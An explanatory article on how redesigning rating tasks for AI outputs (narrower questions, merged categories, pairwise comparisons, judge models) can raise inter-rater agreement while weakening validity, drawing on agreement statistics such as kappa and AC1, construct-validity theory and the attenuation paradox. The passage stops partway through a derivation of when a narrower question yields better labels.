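# Redesigning human judgment tasks to raise agreement, and what it costs in validity

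## Why people disagree when they judge AI outputs

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters (or "annotators" or "labelers"), to judge what the models write. Raters mark answers as correct or incorrect, score them, or pick the better of two, and developers use the resulting labels to test and train models. Raters often disagree with each other. One remedy is to redesign the task by changing the question, the instructions, the answer scale, the items or the raters to make the labels more consistent. But consistency is easier to measure than correctness, and a redesigned task can produce consistent labels that measure something other than what the developer wanted to know.

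### How a judgment becomes a training signal

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt and some model responses. They either score each response by itself, say from 1 to 5, or compare two side by side and choose one.

Training needs scores for far more responses than people could ever read, so the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, the reward. For comparisons the usual recipe, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, set it out, is the Bradley-Terry model. In it, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

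P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The developer then trains the AI to write responses that get high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

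Suppose three of four raters prefer response A to response B. If the developer trains a reward model on all four votes, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' rewards is about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a rater prefers A. But developers commonly take a majority vote first, which gives a 3–1 split the same label as a 4–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways. Even when trained on every individual vote, the models produced about as large a reward gap on pairs that had split the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. An AI trained on such rewards learns one side's preference as if everybody shared it.

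Many scores now come from judge models, which are language models that do the rater's job. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a growing family of methods that take the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria that are scored separately and combined into one number. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used this approach for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules or test cases can score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the lab dropped the conventional reward model and had the AI grade outputs using rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Judge models also label datasets and score benchmarks. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) saw no rigorous procedure for deciding when replacing human raters with a judge model is justified, so in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*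 they proposed a statistical test that needs only a modest set of human-labeled examples. Across ten datasets, some judge models sometimes passed.

People still judge AI outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for hired crowd workers. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses human trainers much as Google uses its thousands of quality raters. Using a judge model instead doesn't remove the disagreement, because somebody has to write the judge's question, and developers usually check its answers against human labels, including those on which people disagreed.

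### One health answer, four reasons to disagree

In an invented example, a user asks an AI whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache while on blood pressure tablets. The AI replies that an occasional dose is fine for most people, gives the usual over-the-counter limit of 1,200 mg a day, and cites a patient leaflet. It also mentions in passing that ibuprofen first went on sale in the 1950s, when it was actually the 1960s. Two raters must mark the answer correct or incorrect, and they disagree.

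Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a careless error, such as misreading 1,200 as 12,000 or hitting the wrong button late in a long session. Raters also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that people gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carelessness may not explain all of that inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "non-attitudes", the labels of raters who have no view about an item and click something because the task requires it. Such labels tend to change when the same rater sees the item again.

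Now suppose both raters read carefully, but the instructions don't cover the wrong date. One rater marks the answer incorrect because it contains a false statement, while the other ignores the date because the question wasn't about the history of ibuprofen. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes people marking AI answers to exam questions against the official answer. One grading habit was to accept an answer that contained the expected information, even if the extra material had errors. Another was to reject answers that left out something in the key. Both habits are sensible, but they lead to different labels.

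A rule about wrong dates would fix that, but the raters might still split because the user never said which tablets. An occasional ibuprofen carries little risk for many people on blood pressure medication, but adding ibuprofen can injure the kidneys of someone taking an ACE inhibitor together with a diuretic, two common drugs for high blood pressure. Raters may therefore answer "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which user they picture, and neither answer is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of split comparisons from two datasets by hand and found an underspecified prompt behind 20% of them in one and 22% in the other.

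Finally, the raters may really differ in what they know or what they value. Suppose both have been told which tablets the user takes. They may still disagree because one is a pharmacist who knows about the kidney risk and the other has never heard of it. Or both may know about the risk and think it is small, but one believes an adult deserves a straight answer while the other considers any reply unsafe if it doesn't say "ask your pharmacist". Rereading the leaflet won't settle this second disagreement, because it is about values.

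Differences in taste and outlook are common. Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of human comparisons, one of 10,000 pairs with four raters each and one of 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like style, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and the preferred length of the answer played a part in 38% and 44% of the cases they examined. A disagreement can have several causes, so these shares overlap. The raters were judging which response was better or more helpful, which depends more on taste than judging whether a response is true, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to factual questions.

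Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in different ways. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of legal annotation, reviews earlier schemes and finds that they list much the same causes: rater error, an imprecise labeling scheme, ambiguous text, personal opinion and changes in a rater's state of mind over time. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes into features of the data, the task and the rater, and add that the same text can be ambiguous under one task and unambiguous under another. The user's unnamed tablets, for example, create ambiguity only if the rater has to decide whether the advice is right for that user. They would be irrelevant if the question were "does the answer state the over-the-counter limit correctly?"

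### What a better-written task can remove

When unclear instructions cause disagreement, rewriting the instructions is an easy fix. Careless errors can only be partly prevented. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend short tasks, practice rounds and small pilot studies in which researchers examine disagreements to see whether the task design caused them. Some errors will remain, but collecting more labels per item reduces the effect of each one.

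With ambiguous items, the cleanest fix is to supply the missing fact. The best evidence that this could help comes from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each of whom had to say whether an AI's response to a health conversation met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. For a subset of the cases, a separate panel process had tagged the kind of uncertainty in the user's prompt:

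| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. One possible explanation is that physicians can agree on how a response should handle an open medical question even when nobody knows the answer.

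Filling in the gaps would probably reduce disagreement only a little, since the tags accounted for just 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split. Habitually strict or lenient graders don't explain much either, since the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and none of the features Borgohain and Mariathas tried could explain it. Because no physician graded the same case twice, we can't tell from the data which disagreements were slips and which were settled differences of opinion. Slips could account for a large part of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who were shown the same borderline breast biopsies a second time agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

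Some disagreement comes from real differences in what raters know or value. A developer can close gaps in knowledge by hiring pharmacists or giving every rater a good reference, but careful wording won't remove differences in values. If the developer instructed raters to "mark down any answer that fails to recommend a pharmacist", they would agree, but only because someone else had made the decision for them.

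Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise, which can be removed, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. They argue that the mix depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Identifying sexist language draws on each person's background, so they would keep that disagreement and study it. Judging the ibuprofen answer falls between the two, which makes it hard to say in advance how much disagreement a redesign should remove.

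### The broad question and the narrow question

The broad question is the one that an overseer (a developer, an auditor or anyone else who relies on the labels) wants answered, which here is "Is this true?" A narrow question, such as "Is this supported by the cited source?", is used instead because raters answer it more consistently.

To answer the broad question about ibuprofen, a rater has to know some pharmacology, guess about the tablets and decide how much risk is acceptable. The narrow question requires only the leaflet and a few minutes, so two raters will probably agree on it more often. But the leaflet may be out of date or written for people who take no other medicine, so it can fully support an answer that is wrong for this user.

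Narrow questions can make hard judgments easier, which is a better reason to use them than tidy data. AI systems increasingly produce work that raters can't assess unaided, such as code that a person can't tell will run just from reading it. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding good behavior that people can't efficiently judge. The aim is to reduce hard judgments to easier ones that people can make reliably. The agenda's examples are more ambitious than rewording a question. In one, an AI assistant helps the rater, and in the other, two strong models debate and a human decides who won. Asking a narrow question is a simpler method of the same kind, and like the others it works only if the easy judgment carries information about the hard one.

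Four kinds of redesign come up again and again:

- Raters judge the output against a source, so that they need to consult only one document and not everything they know.
- The instructions stipulate an interpretation, telling raters which reading of an ambiguous question or term to use.
- The developer removes disputed items, or the raters who dissent, and keeps the labels that are left.
- Raters work through a checklist of smaller questions, and a formula combines their answers into one score.

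Redesigning a judgment task can raise agreement in two ways. It can make the question clearer, so that raters who already had the same thing in mind now give the same label, or it can replace the question with a different one that is easier to agree on. Because agreement rises in both cases, agreement alone can't show whether the labels are still valid, meaning that they measure what the overseer cares about.

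Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA team that sorted television shows into categories of violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Few viewers would accept that category as a description of either show.

Changing the format of a judgment task can change the labels even when agreement between raters stays about the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of AI responses twice, once by scoring each response separately and once by choosing between the two. Agreement was 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. But the preference implied by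 a student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, and raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Some of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their answers when the question stays the same. The study didn't measure how much, because students never repeated a format. Dsouza and Kovatchev tentatively conclude that the two formats may be measuring different things.

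## What agreement statistics show and what they miss

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither rater had read the items, so researchers usually add a statistic that corrects for chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev's agreement scores include this correction.

### Correcting for chance

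For two raters, the most common correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e, or chance agreement, is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual share of "yes" labels but assigned them at random. If both raters say yes to 55% of the answers, they would both say yes 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both say no 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, so P_e is 50.5%. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals P_e, and negative when it is lower.

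Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement, D_o, by the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It can also count scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes alpha and kappa as equivalent when two raters apply unordered labels and skip nothing. They actually differ slightly, by less than 0.01 in the example below, because alpha pools both raters' labels before estimating chance agreement.

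Standards for a good score are mostly convention. Researchers often use a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, described in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On this scale, kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought practitioners would find them useful. Two other common benchmarks are 0.67 and 0.80, which *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) attributes to several authorities on reliability, including Krippendorff.

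An agreement threshold would be more useful if developers knew how much error to expect at that level. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, tried to estimate this for one task, timing events in videos. They added known amounts of error to 300 reference measurements to simulate thousands of raters, then used the simulated raters to relate agreement scores to error. Few labeling projects do anything similar.

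### Twenty more points of agreement, almost no gain over chance

Suppose two raters judge 100 AI answers, first on a broad question and then on a narrow one:

| | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 85 |
| Both say no | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 15 | 5 |
| **Percent agreement** | 70% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50.5% | 82% |
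| **Kappa** | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Agreement rises by 20 points, but kappa hardly changes. Each rater says yes to 55 answers before the redesign and 90 after it. Two raters who say yes that often will agree on most items even if they don't read them.

Counting disagreements makes the small gain in kappa easier to see, because kappa is the proportion by which disagreements fall below the number expected by chance. Before the redesign, the raters had 30 disagreements where chance would have produced 49.5, which is 39% fewer. Afterward, they had 10 where chance would have produced 18, which is 44% fewer.

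Agreement between the raters has moved from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but 100 items are too few to establish a difference that small. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.21 to 0.57 before the redesign and from about 0.16 to 0.73 after it. The second interval is wider because raters now give so few answers a "no".

Someone who wants to catch bad answers should look at agreement on "no" separately. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement on positive and negative ratings as two figures. Each figure is twice the number of items on which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times either rater used it. In the example, the redesign raises agreement on "yes" from 73% to 94% but lowers agreement on "no" from 67% to 50%. This means that when one rater rejects an answer after the redesign, the other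 also rejects it only half the time.

These figures don't show why "yes" became so common. Perhaps nearly all the answers are supported by their sources, and the raters can see that. Or the new question may be so easy to satisfy that bad answers now pass. Both raters could also make the same mistake, one that an expert would spot.

### The dispute over lopsided labels

Many researchers regard kappa's behavior here as a defect and call it the "kappa paradox". In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, kappa was exactly zero on some subsets because one rater had used a single label throughout. For example, if one rater always says yes and the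 other says yes 95% of the time, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so the formula gives a kappa of zero.

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of items. Its suggested replacement is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed as a more stable statistic. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

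AC1 = (P_o − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

Here π is the average share of "yes" labels. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess "yes" or "no" with equal probability on the rest. He took lopsided labels as a sign that raters guessed on few items, so his estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided, while Cohen's rises.

Different agreement formulas can lead to different conclusions about the same ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. In the worked example, AC1 rises from 0.41 to 0.88, so a developer who reported AC1 would call the redesign a clear success.

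Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, think kappa should fall. They point out that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree, which makes it an odd choice. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never both say no to the same item. Percent agreement is 80%, the lowest possible when both raters say yes that often. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

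The best evidence against kappa comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which they knew the right answers. More than 300 people judged which of several bars on a screen was longest. People who had to guess chose between the two longest bars, so two guessers were as likely to agree on the wrong bar as on the right one. Doubling the number of shared wrong answers therefore gives the number of lucky matches. The researchers assembled the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, some balanced and some very lopsided, and compared each statistic with the agreement that remained after removing the lucky matches.

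Percent agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in this true agreement, and kappa and alpha for only 31%. Percent agreement overestimated it by 13 points on average, while kappa and alpha underestimated it by about 31 points. AC1 came closest overall. In the most lopsided sessions, where one answer was right 99% of the time, true agreement averaged 0.56 and kappa 0.04.

This is a serious result, but it depends on how people guess. Zhao and colleagues created the lopsided sessions afterward by resampling, so the raters probably had no chance to learn that one answer was usually right. A rater who has just approved 40 AI answers in a row could learn this, and may click "yes" again when unsure. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. If unsure raters favor the common label, chance agreement rises as labels become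 more lopsided, as kappa assumes. Even then, kappa overcorrects because it treats every label as a potential guess.

Low kappa can also reveal a real problem that percent agreement hides. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes three judge models labeling the same AI answers. In one category nearly every label was "false", so the models agreed on a high percentage of answers. But kappa was low because they disagreed about which few answers to label "true".

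Whether kappa's sensitivity is a flaw therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. When labels are lopsided, kappa can be a badly misleading measure of how carefully raters worked. It is more useful as a warning that the labels may not separate good answers from bad ones, which an overseer usually needs them to do. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and alpha together, because safety labels are often lopsided. That is sensible, but adding answers that are likely to fail would help more in the worked example, because five shared "no" labels are too little data for any formula.

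### Fewer answers to choose from

Developers can also raise agreement by giving raters fewer options. Two raters who score an answer 4 and 5 out of 5 disagree, but they agree if the developer merges 4 and 5 into "good". Merging labels after rating never turns a match into a mismatch, so percent agreement can only rise or stay the same. Kappa can rise or fall, because chance agreement rises too.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models respond to users who challenge their answers. They collected 32,340 responses from 14 models and had a judge model classify each one by whether the AI maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. To check the judge model, one expert labeled 320 of the responses and a second expert labeled 100 of those.

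On items where both experts agreed, the judge model chose their label from the four outcomes only 44.9% of the time. The match rose to 85.2% when Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". The experts also found the finer distinction hard. Their kappa was 0.54 with four outcomes and 0.67 with two.

The 44.9% is oddly low, because the same judge model matched the first expert on 70.9% of all 320 responses, and items on which two experts agree should be easier than average. Alnasser and colleagues don't explain the gap. The experts agreed on only 69 of their 100 shared items, so a small and unusual sample may partly explain the size of the jump. The kappas are better evidence that merging helped.

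Some of the improvement in agreement came automatically from reducing four outcomes to two. In the full set, the judge model labeled 65.0% of responses maintained, 18.4% modified, 15.1% abandoned and 1.5% replaced. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 48% of the time with four outcomes and 72% with two. The rise in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, therefore matters more than the rise in percent agreement.

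Merging categories also discards information. Suppose a user tells an AI that its ibuprofen advice could cause harm. One AI repeats that an occasional dose is fine, and another adds a warning about ACE inhibitors and diuretics. With only two outcomes, both responses count as keeping the claim. Those labels would be enough to check whether AIs give in under pressure, but not whether they improve their advice when a user raises a fair objection.

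Collecting detailed labels and merging them later is safer, since nobody can recover a distinction that raters never recorded. For ordered scales, researchers can also use weighted kappa, which keeps all the scores and gives partial credit for near misses. But weighted kappa doesn't solve the problem of lopsided labels, and the −0.11 in *From Judgments to Issues* was a weighted kappa.

Pairwise comparison removes another source of disagreement, which is that some raters are stricter than others. If a lenient rater scores two responses 5 and 4, and a strict one scores them 3 and 2, their scores don't match, but they agree on which response is better. Chance agreement is also higher with two options. Two raters choosing at random, with every option equally likely, would match 50% of the time when picking between two responses and 20% of the time on a five-point scale, so comparing raw percentages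 across formats is misleading.

Comparison can also lower agreement. Two raters who both score each of two responses 4 agree completely, but if they have to pick a winner, each may choose at random. This could partly explain why Dsouza and Kovatchev found slightly lower agreement for comparisons than for separate scores.

A comparison records which response the rater preferred, but not how good either one is. If two answers about ibuprofen both leave out the kidney risk, the rater picks the better-written one, and the label doesn't show that both were unsafe. A reward model trained only on comparisons also lacks a measure of absolute quality, since adding 10 to every reward would leave all the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged. A single choice also doesn't show how much better the winner was.

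### Consistent within one design

Judge models raise the same questions, and it is cheap to run them many times under different designs. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied three features of the task:

- The model judged offensive language and hate speech separately, or together with one or the other first.
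- It saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave labels alone or labels with a confidence score.

The combinations make 12 task designs, any of which a researcher could reasonably have chosen. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels each for offensive language and hate speech.

Reiter and colleagues then calculated agreement in three ways. For repeated runs of one design, they used Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two sets of labels. For the other comparisons, they took each model's most common label over the three runs and used Cohen's kappa.

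| Judge model | Repeated runs, same design | Different designs | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| **All models (median)** | **0.91** | **0.76** | **0.54** |

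The figures for individual models are averages. Every model agreed most with itself on repeated runs, less with itself under another design, and least with people. Taking the most common of three labels removes some random variation, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 probably understates the effect of changing the design.

Llama 4 was the most consistent model on repeated runs, so a developer choosing a judge model by consistency would have picked it, even though four of the other six agreed with the human majority more often. The human labels aren't necessarily right, since people disagree about what is offensive, and Reiter and colleagues use them only as a reference point.

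Repeating a run can't reveal the effect of a design, because every run uses the same design. Showing tweets in batches of six lowered the share labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. All three runs include that shift, so they still agree. Labeling more tweets in the same way doesn't reveal the effect either. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive tweets is ±1.5 points. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation from repeated runs, task designs and models, the margin grew to ±12.8 points. Estimates of the share of these same tweets that were hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

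The models' stated confidence tracked their own repeated answers more closely than it tracked human labels, so asking for it didn't solve the problem. Asking also raised the share of tweets they labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

These results may not carry over to factual questions, which leave less room for interpretation. But the study changed only the format of the task. Replacing "is this true?" with "is this supported by the cited source?" changes what the rater is asked to look for, which could easily move the labels further than batching did.

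A task design can affect a judge model differently than it affects people, so testing it on people isn't enough if a model will do the labeling. Reiter and colleagues reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. Both human and model labels shifted between versions, the models' somewhat more. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by about 6 points, but raised the models' share by nearly 3 points on average.

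## What validity means, and when a narrower question gives better labels

Agreement statistics compare raters with each other. To judge validity, a developer has to compare the labels with the property the overseer cares about, such as whether an answer is true. Usually nobody has a record of that property, since a developer who knew which answers were true wouldn't need raters. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and most of the vocabulary for discussing validity comes from their work.

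### Measuring something nobody can observe directly

Some tests have a criterion, a separate measurement that everyone accepts. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks cares only whether the scores predict job performance. No such measurement exists for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called an attribute like this a construct and described how to check that a test measures it. The researcher sets out how the construct should relate to things people can observe, then checks whether the scores fit those relationships. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of expected relationships a nomological network.

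In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, but not with social class or career goals. Of the two, only anxiety explains all of these results, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety.

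Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* extended this reasoning to any score, including scores for objects such as works of art, so it also applies to labels that describe an AI's answer rather than a person. If labels measure the truth of medical answers, they should drop when someone plants an error in an answer, match what a specialist finds after a long investigation, and not depend on how confident the prose sounds.

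Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Labels from the question "is this supported by the leaflet?" can be an excellent measure of faithfulness to the leaflet and a poor measure of truth. He described two main threats:

- **Construct underrepresentation** means that the measure leaves out part of the construct. The leaflet question leaves out the user's other tablets.
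- **Construct-irrelevant variance** means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with difficult reading passages, on which poor readers get low scores whatever they know. Raters who judge truth may similarly favor polished writing.

Narrowing a question often reduces irrelevant variance but increases underrepresentation. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. One had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team labeled whole exchanges rather than single sentences because this would raise agreement. As a result, several references to a woman wanting sex counted as one. The researcher regretted this because hearing a claim five times affects listeners more than hearing it once.

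Unlike that team, other teams may not notice what they are giving up. In an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education, raters label engagement with high agreement, but the AI that learns from them systematically misses quiet engagement.

People can also disagree about which influences are irrelevant. Messick noted that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teachers' standards counted it as part of a broader ability called "mathematical power". A similar question arises if raters reward an answer about ibuprofen for adding "ask your pharmacist". The reminder doesn't affect whether the answer is true, but it may well be part of good advice.

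### Clarifying the question or replacing it

A redesign only clarifies the task if an ideal rater, who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes, would give every answer the same label under the new question as under the broad question the overseer had in mind. If some labels would change, the redesign replaces the question. For example, telling raters to ignore wrong dates clarifies the task if the overseer only ever cared about the medical advice. But telling them to check the leaflet replaces the question, because the ideal rater would know when the leaflet is wrong for this user.

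The test is harder to apply when the overseer never decided what the broad question meant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the instructions define it as "informative", the first rater's task stays the same, but the second can no longer reward an answer for calming a frightened patient. Whether this clarifies or replaces the question depends on what the overseer meant by "helpful". If the overseer never thought about frightened patients, there is no earlier meaning to check, so whoever writes the new instructions is choosing one. That can be reasonable, but the developer should report it as a decision about what to measure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on AI and differing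 human values, similarly recommends that benchmark authors justify why their raters are the right reference for the values they want to measure.

A replacement can also be a better measure than the judgment it replaced. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. The height of a column of mercury tracked what people felt, even though it doesn't look like a measure of how hot something feels, and different observers read it the same way. It also revealed regularities that touch couldn't, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then nobody would have rejected a thermometer reading because the water felt warmer.

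Checking sources might improve on a rater's sense of what is true as a thermometer improves on a hand in the water, especially when the rater knows little about the subject. But agreement between observers was only one of the thermometer's advantages, so a narrow question would also need evidence beyond agreement. For example, it could be shown to predict which answers specialists later find to be wrong better than direct judgments of truth do.

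### When more consistency makes a measure worse

In 1954 Jane Loevinger argued that removing random error from a measure can, past a certain point, make it less valid. She called this the attenuation paradox. Attenuation is the weakening of correlations by random error, so removing error should make a measure more valid. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the idea to earlier work by Gulliksen and to an analysis by Tucker, who considered a test whose questions are all equally difficult. If those questions were perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

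Suppose a developer scores AI answers with ten yes/no checks and counts the passes. Each check is a noisy test of whether the answer is better than average, and the quality of the answers follows a bell curve. The developer makes the checks more and more consistent with each other:

| Correlation between two checks | Reliability of the total score | Correlation of the total score with quality |
|---|---|---|
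| 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The perfectly reliable score tracks quality slightly less well than the score with a reliability of 0.66. With noisy checks, an answer just above average passes five or six of the ten, and an excellent one passes nearly all. Both answers score ten if the checks are perfectly consistent, so the developer can't tell which is better.

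Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that ordinary correlation was the wrong statistic here because it assumes a straight-line relationship. The paradox remained with a better statistic but was smaller, and he thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurred in real tests. He also argued that a test's usefulness depends on the decision it has to support. In the example, a developer who only wants to separate above-average answers from the rest should choose the perfectly consistent checks, because they sort every answer correctly. According to Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, even Tucker concluded that in practice too much reliability was safer than too little.

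The paradox probably matters little for most human labels, which are much less reliable than the scores in the bottom rows. The ten checks in the example also all measure the same thing, so the construct doesn't change. Cronbach and Meehl warned of a different problem when they wrote that "high internal consistency may lower validity". Good medical advice has to be accurate, safe and complete, and an answer can have one of these qualities without the others. A developer who drops the checks that correlate poorly with the rest could end up with a very consistent measure of accuracy alone.

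In 1994 Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. She was interested in assessments such as student portfolios, where readers who know the context can discuss their interpretations instead of scoring independently. Similarly, two doctors might at first disagree about the ibuprofen answer, then compare reasons and discover that one of them had overlooked the diuretic. Their joint conclusion could be sound even though their first labels differed.

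Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, thought validity was possible without reliability if reliability means a correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion. Someone who relies on untrustworthy evidence can be right only by luck. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, saw a role for both standardized scoring and judgment in context, and wanted judgment in context to count for more than it had.

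Raters of AI answers usually work alone and often record only a click, with no reasons or discussion for a developer to examine. The developer then has little evidence besides consistency that the ratings are credible. For labels like these, low reliability limits validity by an amount that can be calculated.

### The break-even point

Treat a label as a true value, T, plus random error. Its reliability, r, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from variation in T:

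r = Var(T) / Var(label)

If the error is unrelated to T, the covariance between the label and T is just Var(T). Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation between them:

corr(label, T) = SD(T) / SD(label) = √r

So a label from the broad question, with reliability r_b, correlates with the broad construct at √r_b. A narrow label, with reliability r_n, correlates with its own construct at √r_n. If the two constructs correlate at rho, and the narrow label's error is unrelated to the broad construct, then the narrow label correlates with the broad construct at rho × √r_n. The narrow question gives better labels when

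rho × √r_n > √r_b, or rho > √(r_b / r_n)

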